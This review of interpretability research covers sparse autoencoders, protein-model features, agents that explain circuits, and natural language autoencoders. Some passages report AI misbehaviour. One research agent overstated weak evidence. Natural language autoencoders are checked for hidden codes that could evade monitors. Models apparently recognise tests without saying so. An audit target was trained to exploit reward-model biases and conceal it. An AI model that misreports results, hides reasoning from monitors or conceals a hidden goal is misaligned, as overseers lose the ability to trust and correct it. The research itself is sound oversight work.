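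The mixtures accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck, another famous German physicist. So the experiment shows that many features contain simpler parts, but not that they consist entirely of those parts. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size is correct and advise researchers to try several for the task at hand.

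### Many features for a concept, many concepts for a feature

Since a feature's label comes from the examples that activate it, Zhang and colleagues define both a human concept and a feature as a set of inputs, so they can measure how far the two agree. Three features might each be active for every picture of a tiger, while one of them is also active for every picture of a car. The matching between concepts and features is then many-to-many, and no single feature can be identified as the tiger feature.

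In June 2026, they reported how common this is in 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2 2B. They used a concept with an unambiguous definition, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they found the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The tokens that activated the feature approximately matched the tokens beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases.

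The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Features of this kind tended to respond to tokens with the letter in second place, so "the letter near the start" is a better description than "the first letter", though still approximate. A rule for the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, which would ordinarily have suggested that the label was settled, but its F1 over the model's whole vocabulary was 0.55.

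A search from a human concept to its feature, and then to the concept that best fitted that feature, returned to the original concept 0.3% of the time. Pairs of features sometimes fitted a description better than either feature alone. For example, one feature responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs about sorting. The tokens that activated both were words such as "add", "insert" and "delete", which programmers would recognise as ways of changing a list.

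Other combinations had no apparent meaning, even though their features were active together far more often than expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues argue that a feature seems to have several unrelated meanings only relative to human vocabulary, because under their definition the inputs that activate it form one concept. This argument is a useful corrective to treating every such feature as defective. But the definition makes any set of inputs a concept, however arbitrary, so further evidence is needed to show that the subject model treats the set as a unit. Their letter experiment also concerns spelling, and concepts about meaning may behave differently.

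### Known and unknown concepts

These results suggest that an autoencoder is a poor tool for finding a concept specified in advance, and Peng and colleagues agree. They review one set of experiments with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used Gemma-2-9b's activations directly. In another set, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods did better than the autoencoder, including simply asking a language model whether a text contained the concept.

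Sparse autoencoders also did worse than ordinary instructions or further training at making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. In response to findings like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its sparse autoencoder research.

Peng and colleagues argue that the researchers tested sparse autoencoders on the wrong use. In each of these tasks, a person supplies the concept at the start. A classifier trained on the raw activations has an advantage there, because an autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in them. But someone has to choose a concept before the classifier can be trained, whereas an autoencoder can produce a list of candidate concepts.

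The main example is a study of which news headlines attract readers. An earlier study started with a hypothesis about negative language. The newer method instead trains an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines and then looks for features that predict how many people respond. Researchers have also used closely related methods to find out what a language model represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

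The distinction accounts well for the results that Peng and colleagues discuss, although they rely mainly on two papers for each side. Their term "unknown" only means that nobody specified the concept in advance, and they define concepts by their descriptions in natural language. The concepts from the headlines include protests, economic inequality and climate change, which all belong to Been Kim's H, the concepts that people already have. Researchers can use an autoencoder to find familiar concepts they hadn't thought to test, which is valuable, but this evidence doesn't show that they can use it to find new ones.

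### Features of a protein model

Biology offers a better chance of finding concepts that people lack, because its models learn from sequences that nobody can read fluently. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied autoencoders to ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They used its smallest version, which has six layers of 320 neurons, and extracted 10,240 features per layer.

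Simon and Zou compared the features with annotations from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein entries. After they removed the rarer annotations, 433 concepts remained, including binding sites, structural patterns and functional regions. One feature was active on only two amino acids in each of 45 regions called tyrosine recombinase domains, and nowhere else. Because these regions are hundreds of amino acids long, its recall was 0.011 and its F1 would have been about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1.

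With this measure and a cutoff of 0.5, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 individual neurons matched, covering at most 15 concepts. Autoencoders trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights had hundreds of features for single amino acids, but none for more complex biological concepts. Heap and colleagues had found that label scores often failed to distinguish trained language models from random ones, so this is a more convincing control.

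Simon and Zou used the Swiss-Prot annotations to select autoencoders as well as to name features. For each layer, they trained 20 autoencoders with different settings and kept the one whose best features matched the Swiss-Prot concepts most closely. They trained the autoencoders without labels, but used human categories to choose which set of features other biologists would see.

Features matched to the same label could also respond to different things. Three features were named after a barrel-shaped structure found in proteins called TonB-dependent receptors. One was specific to that structure, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two, which scored 0.793 and 0.611, responded to similar barrels in many kinds of protein. The name was too narrow for them, much as "crosswalk" was for the unit that responded to horizontal lines.

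### The features that matched nothing

Across all layers, Swiss-Prot provided names for fewer than 20% of the features. Simon and Zou grouped features with similar directions and found families, such as one for enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe a random sample of 1,200 features, some with Swiss-Prot matches and some without. For each feature, Claude received about 40 proteins with different levels of activation, along with their Swiss-Prot entries. It then used its description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72.

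The vocabulary now came from the database's written text, which is much richer than its categories. Claude still had the test proteins' Swiss-Prot entries when it made its predictions, so the score depends partly on what biologists had already recorded about those proteins.

Feature 8386 had no matching annotation. Claude described it as detecting a hexapeptide beta helix, and the proteins that activated it most strongly had structures that fitted this description. Claude's predictions were less accurate for this feature than for two that tracked well-known patterns. Simon and Zou suggest that this is because the helix occurs in proteins with very different functions, which makes it harder to predict from their database entries. They did not test the feature in a laboratory. The case shows that an autoencoder can find a pattern that the database's categories omit, although biologists had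 already named this one.

Other checks concerned proteins with missing annotations. Feature 939 responded to one amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the corresponding Swiss-Prot annotation. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in InterPro, another database, and found that it did contain a Nudix pattern, which Swiss-Prot had failed to annotate.

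Simon and Zou also used a feature for sugar-attaching enzymes to suggest where binding sites might be in unannotated proteins. They based this on a similar protein whose annotated binding sites lay next to the amino acids that activated the feature. They note that someone still has to verify these suggestions.

They also tested whether changing some features affects ESM-2's predictions. Three features were active on the amino acid glycine where it occurs at every third position, as it does in collagen. Raising these features at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features that simply detected glycine affected only the position where the researchers changed them.

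Outside reviewers of *InterPLM* on PREreview questioned whether an autoencoder was needed to find the missing Nudix annotation. They thought that comparing the protein's sequence with those of known proteins, as biologists routinely do, would probably have revealed the pattern too. They wrote that the discovery would be more useful if such tools had failed. The objection to the method's practical value is fair, but the example still confirms that the feature tracks a real pattern.

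Existing databases leave room for discoveries. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (2025), one leading collection of short functional patterns had only about 350 entries in 2025, and models trained on such lists inherit their biases. When a protein feature is useful for prediction but has no known function, *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams et al., 2025) treats it as a hypothesis about an unknown mechanism.

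### Checks outside the model

Comparing features with measurements not used in training provides stronger evidence than a plausible description. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) compared features with laboratory measurements of how much mutations damage a protein, none of which were used to train the autoencoders. Proteins lost more function when a mutation reduced a feature's activation at more positions. But the researchers had chosen features that matched known annotations, such as binding sites, so the result supports features that already have names.

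An independent test found that another feature's name was partly right. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, had linked the feature to prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (2026) tested it on new genomes. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to unrelated DNA. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal representations.

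Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied the internals of a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. In January 2026, it reported that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. A simple classifier that used only those lengths reached an AUROC of 0.78, meaning it would rank a random patient above a random healthy person 78% of the time. Goodfire reports on its *Life Sciences* page that the classifier also works on an independent group of people, although it describes the study as a pilot. Biologists could already name and measure fragment length, so the discovery was a new use for an existing concept.

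## Agents graded against published circuit explanations

Researchers rarely have an independent measurement for checking explanations of how a language model's parts work together. Instead, they often grade an automated explanation by comparing it with what human experts have published about the same parts, which makes the experts' vocabulary the standard.

### The "name mover" heads

The best-known of these explanations concerns indirect object identification, the task that Sutter and colleagues used with Pythia. Given "Mary and John arrived at the shop, and John handed a drink to", a model should answer "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. They chose the task partly because a person can write a short algorithm for it, which lists the names so far, drops any that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains.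 They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, and the three main classes correspond to the three steps.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. The preference fell most when they did this to heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer number, then the head number). These heads attended strongly to "Mary", so they guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name mover heads. To test this, they applied each head's copying weights to single names and checked whether the same name was among the five tokens the head promoted most. The name was among them in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

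The evidence for this name is good, but other parts of the explanation are less well supported. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit as "backup name movers". They skipped some checks on two other classes of head for lack of time.

### An agent that designs its own experiments

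*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether an AI agent could write such explanations. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studies one component at a time. It starts with initial results, then repeatedly proposes several hypotheses and requests experiments until it is ready to write a short description. Claude then groups components with similar descriptions.

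The agent has a tool for numbering tokens and three standard tools. The first shows which tokens a head attends to. The second, the logit lens, shows which next tokens a component's output would favour if the model converted it directly into a prediction. The third replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, much as an interchange intervention does.

In one run on head 9.9, the agent saw that the head attended to the person who wasn't acting, then tested it on sentences with other verbs, three people, or companies in place of people. It concluded that the head performs "human recipient identification" in social situations. In Wang's account, the head only copies a name, and other heads keep it from attending to "John". The agent studied 9.9 on its own, so it attributed to one head a result that several heads produce together.

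The agent can use any English words, but people still supply a good deal:

- the task and 20 example prompts;
- the circuit, and the position in the text at which to study each component;
- the tools;
- written guidance on how to interpret the results;
- the answer key.

The guidance also supplies some vocabulary by telling the agent to test whether a component carries "semantic" or "positional" information. The agent then reported that head 9.9 carries positional information and not the identity of a name. The published account needs both terms, because the head finds the right name largely by position and then copies its identity.

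### Level with a simpler method

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on six published analyses. Two cover indirect objects, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The others cover choosing a year later than a given one, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box. As judge, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published roles for the circuit being analysed. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, with an average of 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds for each component.

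For comparison, Claude also wrote descriptions in a single pass from a fixed set of results, as language models do when they label features. Both systems did fairly well, though neither consistently matched the experts. The agent did about as well as the single-pass method, despite running experiments.

Haklay and colleagues point out that an agent gets no credit in this comparison for a better research process. The comparison is also coarse, since each circuit has only two to seven published roles. In the circuit for years, all eight attention heads find the starting year and all four MLPs (components that process each position separately) do the comparing, so knowing a component's type would be enough to pick the right role. Because the judge has to choose from the published roles, a description in better terms than the experts' could at most count as a match for the nearest one.

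### Problems with the answer key

Some of the published roles are questionable. The answer key for Pythia-160M lists head 2.6 as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label might still be accurate for the sentences used in the original study, but it suggests that the head behaves this way on text in general.

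The answer key for the box-tracking circuit lists 40 "value fetcher" heads that should attend to the correct object. Haklay and colleagues tested the heads on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of the examples, and one did so in 2%.

Three of the answer keys concern GPT-2 small, and they often give the same head different names:

| Head | Indirect objects | Acronyms | Later years |
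|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | Letter mover | – |
| 5.8 | Induction | Information bridge | – |
| 6.9 | Induction | – | Year identification |
| 8.11 | – | Letter mover | Year identification |

Experts describe head 9.9 as moving names in a task about names and as moving letters in a task about letters. Both descriptions may be true, but the words "names" and "letters" come from the tasks the experts chose. An agent that called 9.9 a general copying head might be closer to the truth than either description it would be graded against.

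Researchers have already replaced one of the names in this way. Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 a "negative name mover" because it worked against the correct name, and speculated that it helps the model hedge. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head on ordinary web text and found that it lowers the probability of a word that earlier layers are predicting and that has already appeared. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect remained. In the task with names, "Mary" is the repeated word that other heads predict, so 10.7 looks like a name mover running in reverse. Haklay's answer key for GPT-2 small still uses the older name.

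A model may not use a single circuit for a task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters. An agent whose prompts mostly used one order could correctly describe a mechanism that is obscured in the published circuit, which is averaged over prompts.

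### Remembered and guessed explanations

An agent can also match the answer key by recalling the original paper. When asked about the indirect object circuit without any experimental results, Claude listed all three name movers by number, along with most of the other heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit, with some errors. The one-shot system used the phrase "name mover" in one description of head 9.9.

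This is easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use Wang's terms. A search for borrowed words would find only some of the borrowing. Knowing the circuit also did not guarantee a perfect score.

Claude did not recognise the box-tracking study, but it guessed that the model would link each object to its box, find the box named in the question, and copy the object. This is broadly what the study had found. The literature contains few circuits, and most of them are built from attention heads that detect, move or copy something, so a sensible guess will often resemble the published answer.

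*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that tried to replicate Wang's result. The agent's circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, so it slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have remembered the published conclusion. They discovered the problem by using a second agent to check the code and data as well as the final report. Across 30 research projects, this evaluator agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% when it could not run the code. Checking how an agent reached its conclusion is therefore a practical way to catch some errors that comparing final answers misses.

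### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They shuffled each result at random and mixed it with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The evidence is intact at α = 0 and entirely shuffled at α = 1. Both systems became much less accurate once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't explain their scores.

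Accuracy hardly changed below α = 0.7, which is harder to interpret. The systems may have been relying on memory, or they may have found the pattern despite the noise. Suppose 9.9 gives 80% of its attention to the recipient in every prompt. At α = 0.7, the recipient keeps at least 24%, while the word favoured by the shuffling gets at least 56%. If that word varies between prompts, the recipient is still the only word that stands out in all of them.

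Even the drop above 0.7 doesn't show where the descriptions came from. Claude could use the evidence to work out which remembered role fits a head, then describe that role in Wang's vocabulary. Its accuracy would fall with noise in the same way.

### Swapping heads instead of comparing words

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights (KQ) that determines where it attends and another (OV) that determines what it copies from there. The researchers swap each set separately and compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

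dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ [√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)]

They average this over 40 examples and use the distances to grade a grouping with the silhouette score. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group, and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.10 and b = 0.25 scores 0.6. If it were in the wrong group and the two values were reversed, it would score −0.6. The table gives the average over all heads, with the best run in brackets.

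| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

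The published groups beat random ones on every task, so the measure picks up something real. Groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones, except on Pythia-160M, where the two were almost unrelated. On acronyms, the best runs of both systems scored well above the experts. They may have found a better grouping, but with so many runs and only eight heads, luck could also plausibly explain the scores.

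This test removes human vocabulary from the grading, but it scores only how the agent groups the heads. If the agent gave the three name movers a meaningless label, their score would be the same, so someone still has to check whether the description of a group is true.

The distances depend on how the swap is done. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared exchanging two whole layers with copying one layer over the other. In one model, Qwen3-8B, the two methods identified different layers as safe to remove, and removing the layers chosen by exchanging did several times less damage. A swap may also look harmless only because backup heads have compensated for it.

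### Where the agents' causal tests fail

An alternative is to build circuits whose roles are known in advance and that no model has read about. In June 2026, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduced a benchmark of 84 small circuits with 163 components. Each circuit comes from a network trained so that particular components correspond to variables in a short program. In one network, which outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", an MLP detects each "x" and an attention head averages the results. The researchers left out indirect object identification because agents might remember it.

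Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention, trying up to three hypotheses. Only afterwards does it see a list of five role tags (indicator, aggregator, router, mapper and combiner) and choose one, so the tags can't restrict its hypotheses. The researchers ran HyVE with four language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
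|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

An agent could get most of the role tags right without running any experiments. Attention heads are always tagged as aggregators or routers, and MLPs always get one of the other three tags. Answering "aggregator" for every head and "mapper" for every MLP would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. The descriptions are a better guide than the role tags to what the agents understood.

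Except with Qwen, the hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations, and most of the problems arose in testing them. Some plans tested only part of a hypothesis. In the "x" circuit, the agent claimed that the attention head computes the running fraction and attends mainly to "x" tokens. It planned to disable the head and check whether the output got worse. This would show whether the head matters, but not where it attends, and it actually attends equally to all earlier positions. Other plans were sound, but the code failed. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans but had the most trouble running them. The ratings of the plans are rough because they cover only 17 components and the two human raters often disagreed.

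It is hard to tell from an agent's final answer whether it tested anything. When the researchers removed the testing stage, the share of tasks described correctly fell by between 1 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same Claude model, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases, it never loaded the network and inferred the task from the examples.

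Every circuit in the benchmark began as a program with named variables, so people can describe each component's role in words. This may not be true of networks that learn from ordinary text. The researchers therefore also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or seems to use, to add three numbers. They first worked out the components' roles themselves through interventions.

One of the ten was a head that attends mostly to the third number. With Claude, HyVE first proposed that it was a main route for that number, but disabling it did not lower accuracy. HyVE then proposed that it was a backup, and disabled it together with the two heads that normally carry the number. Accuracy fell well below the level with only those two disabled, which confirmed the new description. Claude described eight of the ten components correctly, GPT-5.4 six, and Gemini only one. Gemini's errors often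 came from treating any component whose output pointed to the answer as one that helped produce it.

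## Natural language autoencoders and the origin of their English

HyVE tests its description of a component after writing it, whereas a natural language autoencoder makes a test part of the explainer's training. One language model turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, another tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone, and training rewards them for a close match. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), and used it to examine Claude models before release. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a similar method at about the same time.

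In a natural language autoencoder, English text replaces the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so nobody has to label features afterwards. An explanation can in principle use any English phrase.

### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer, which acts as the explainer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding (the list of numbers that normally represents the token), and it writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which acts as the scorer, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the passages, and a simple learned formula converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

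If h is the original activation, scaled to a length of 1, z is the text and AR(z) is the estimate, training minimises

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and text that doesn't help scores 0.

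The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes the verbalizer more likely to write text that leads to good reconstructions. The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after a preparatory stage called the warm start, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training in the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so the method takes a lot of compute and an auditor can't read every position in a long transcript.

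### Where the English comes from

The loss does not require English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the text need not be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Two large models could use a private code instead, and in some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

The English comes from the warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes descriptions of passages cut off at random points. The verbalizer learns to produce each description from the activation where the passage ends, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description.

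Claude never sees the activation. Its prompt asks for the four or five features that would be most important to a language model for predicting the next words, with a focus on what the model must be "thinking about". The prompt suggests ten types of feature, including grammatical constraints (such as an unclosed bracket), genre, tone, the direction of an argument, repeated patterns and expressions of uncertainty. The last feature must describe the very end of the passage. For a history of Korean court politics that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude mentioned the formal chronicle style and the need to finish the word "Joseon".

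Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. They wanted descriptions that resembled the verbalizer's eventual task, and a literal summary would not have. To limit the bias, they mostly used ordinary text instead of chats, where Claude might have brought in ideas about how an AI assistant thinks. They did not study the effect carefully.

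A second mechanism keeps the text close to this starting point. During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer is penalized more the further its next-token probabilities move from those it had after the warm start. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In its usual form, the penalty is heaviest for words that the warm-started verbalizer would almost never have written, so it discourages gibberish but would also discourage a new term for an unfamiliar concept. Even the layout of Claude's descriptions, short paragraphs with bold headings, survived training.

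### Changing the warm start

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) tests how much Claude's descriptions matter. Zhang and Turner trained several autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, varying only the instructions to Claude.

In the first experiment, every description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed that sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude wrote a love of Carthage into each description, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned it within 200 steps. The text has a length limit, so words that don't help to rebuild the activation take space from words that do.

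In another experiment, they told Claude to write false statements related to the passage. Another Claude model later judged whether the verbalizer's claims fitted the text.

| Measure | Ordinary descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's own text, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
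| Plausible claims in the finished autoencoder | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed almost equally well, although one made hardly any plausible claims. Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons. First, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when the rest was false, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, false claims may vary with the text in a regular way. If a verbalizer always described recipes as books about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to treat "dogs" as a sign of a recipe.

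This matters for the ordinary warm start too. Training removed the sentence about Carthage because it was the same for every activation. But describing texts by genre and grammar produces different words for different texts, which the reconstructor can use. Reinforcement learning would have little effect on this habit, whether or not the subject model's own concepts divide texts that way.

The experiment used a small model and a small amount of data, and its false descriptions are an extreme case. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made more accurate claims. Zhang and Turner report that the text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about specific details. This autoencoder's FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen autoencoder in the table, so a higher FVE doesn't mean that the descriptions are more accurate.

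### Tests for a hidden code and for false claims

A readable explanation could still contain a code, for example in the order of its paragraphs or the choice between synonyms. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations and measured the change in FVE. Paraphrasing, shuffling the points and translating the text into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training.

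Two other rewrites caused large drops. One condensed the text to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictions to make it coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute both drops to lost information, which is reasonable. But if contradictory statements help the reconstructor, it must be using them as clues without relying on the explanation being consistent.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) also found little sign of a private code in the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen. A separate model paraphrased each explanation. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. However, about 5% of the paraphrases moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and a person reading them couldn't tell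 which ones did. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes another approach, comparing scores from the verbalizer's own reconstructor with scores from an independent one.

False claims are a more serious problem than hidden codes. Most of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's false claims were related to the text. For example, its explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Deleting a true claim generally harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to look for themes and repeated claims. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and the quality of the writing declined.

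*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as training progressed. It combined these claims and writing defects into one index, whose correlation with the fraction of variance explained (FVE) ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. This doesn't show that better reconstruction requires more errors, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other.

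For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The explanations were still informative, since a model that saw only an explanation picked the real continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. The check for support compares claims with the text and not with the subject model's computation, so an unsupported claim may still reflect something the subject model associates with the text.

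Lek and colleagues identify a limit in the loss itself. Let μ be the average of all the activations that are compatible with an explanation. The best average loss that any reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The four directions cancel out, so μ is 0 and the loss is 2. An explanation that rules out north and south is informative, but east and west also cancel out, so the loss is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no extra reward.

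Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor use the text to remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation. Text that rules out north and south now helps, because the blurred copy may suggest whether east or west is right. Across three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of unsupported claims. Flow-NLA still rewards text for helping to predict the activation, so false claims that help with prediction can survive.

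### Edited explanations and a faulty training set

The reconstructor also lets researchers turn an edited explanation into an intervention. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then calculated

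Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They scaled Δ to a chosen strength and added it to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", although this worked only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the plan for the rhyme.

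The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so Δ might just have made that word more likely. In a second experiment, which avoided this problem, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about the situation.

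Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the activation might instead represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards a particular output, either of which would respond to the edit in the same way. The experiment shows that the activation influences the answer, but the word "belief" comes from the researchers. The result was also fragile, and it did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

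Evidence from outside the autoencoder is more convincing. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such transcripts, each in a different language, the explanations named the eventual language well before the model used it. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English but not the replies, and they later found training data of this kind.

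The explanations have also suggested that models recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, reports signs of this on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark but in under 1% of real conversations. The signs tended to become less common when researchers made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way.

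Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a vector derived from prompts that told the model it was being tested, and more explanations then mentioned testing. Formatting is less likely to account for this result. But the result shows only that the verbalizer can report the idea of a test when researchers insert it, not that the idea was there in ordinary transcripts.

### An audit in which sparse autoencoders did not help

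Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two kinds of autoencoder in an auditing game. Researchers had deliberately misaligned the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these supposed biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to find the common cause of the target's odd behaviour.

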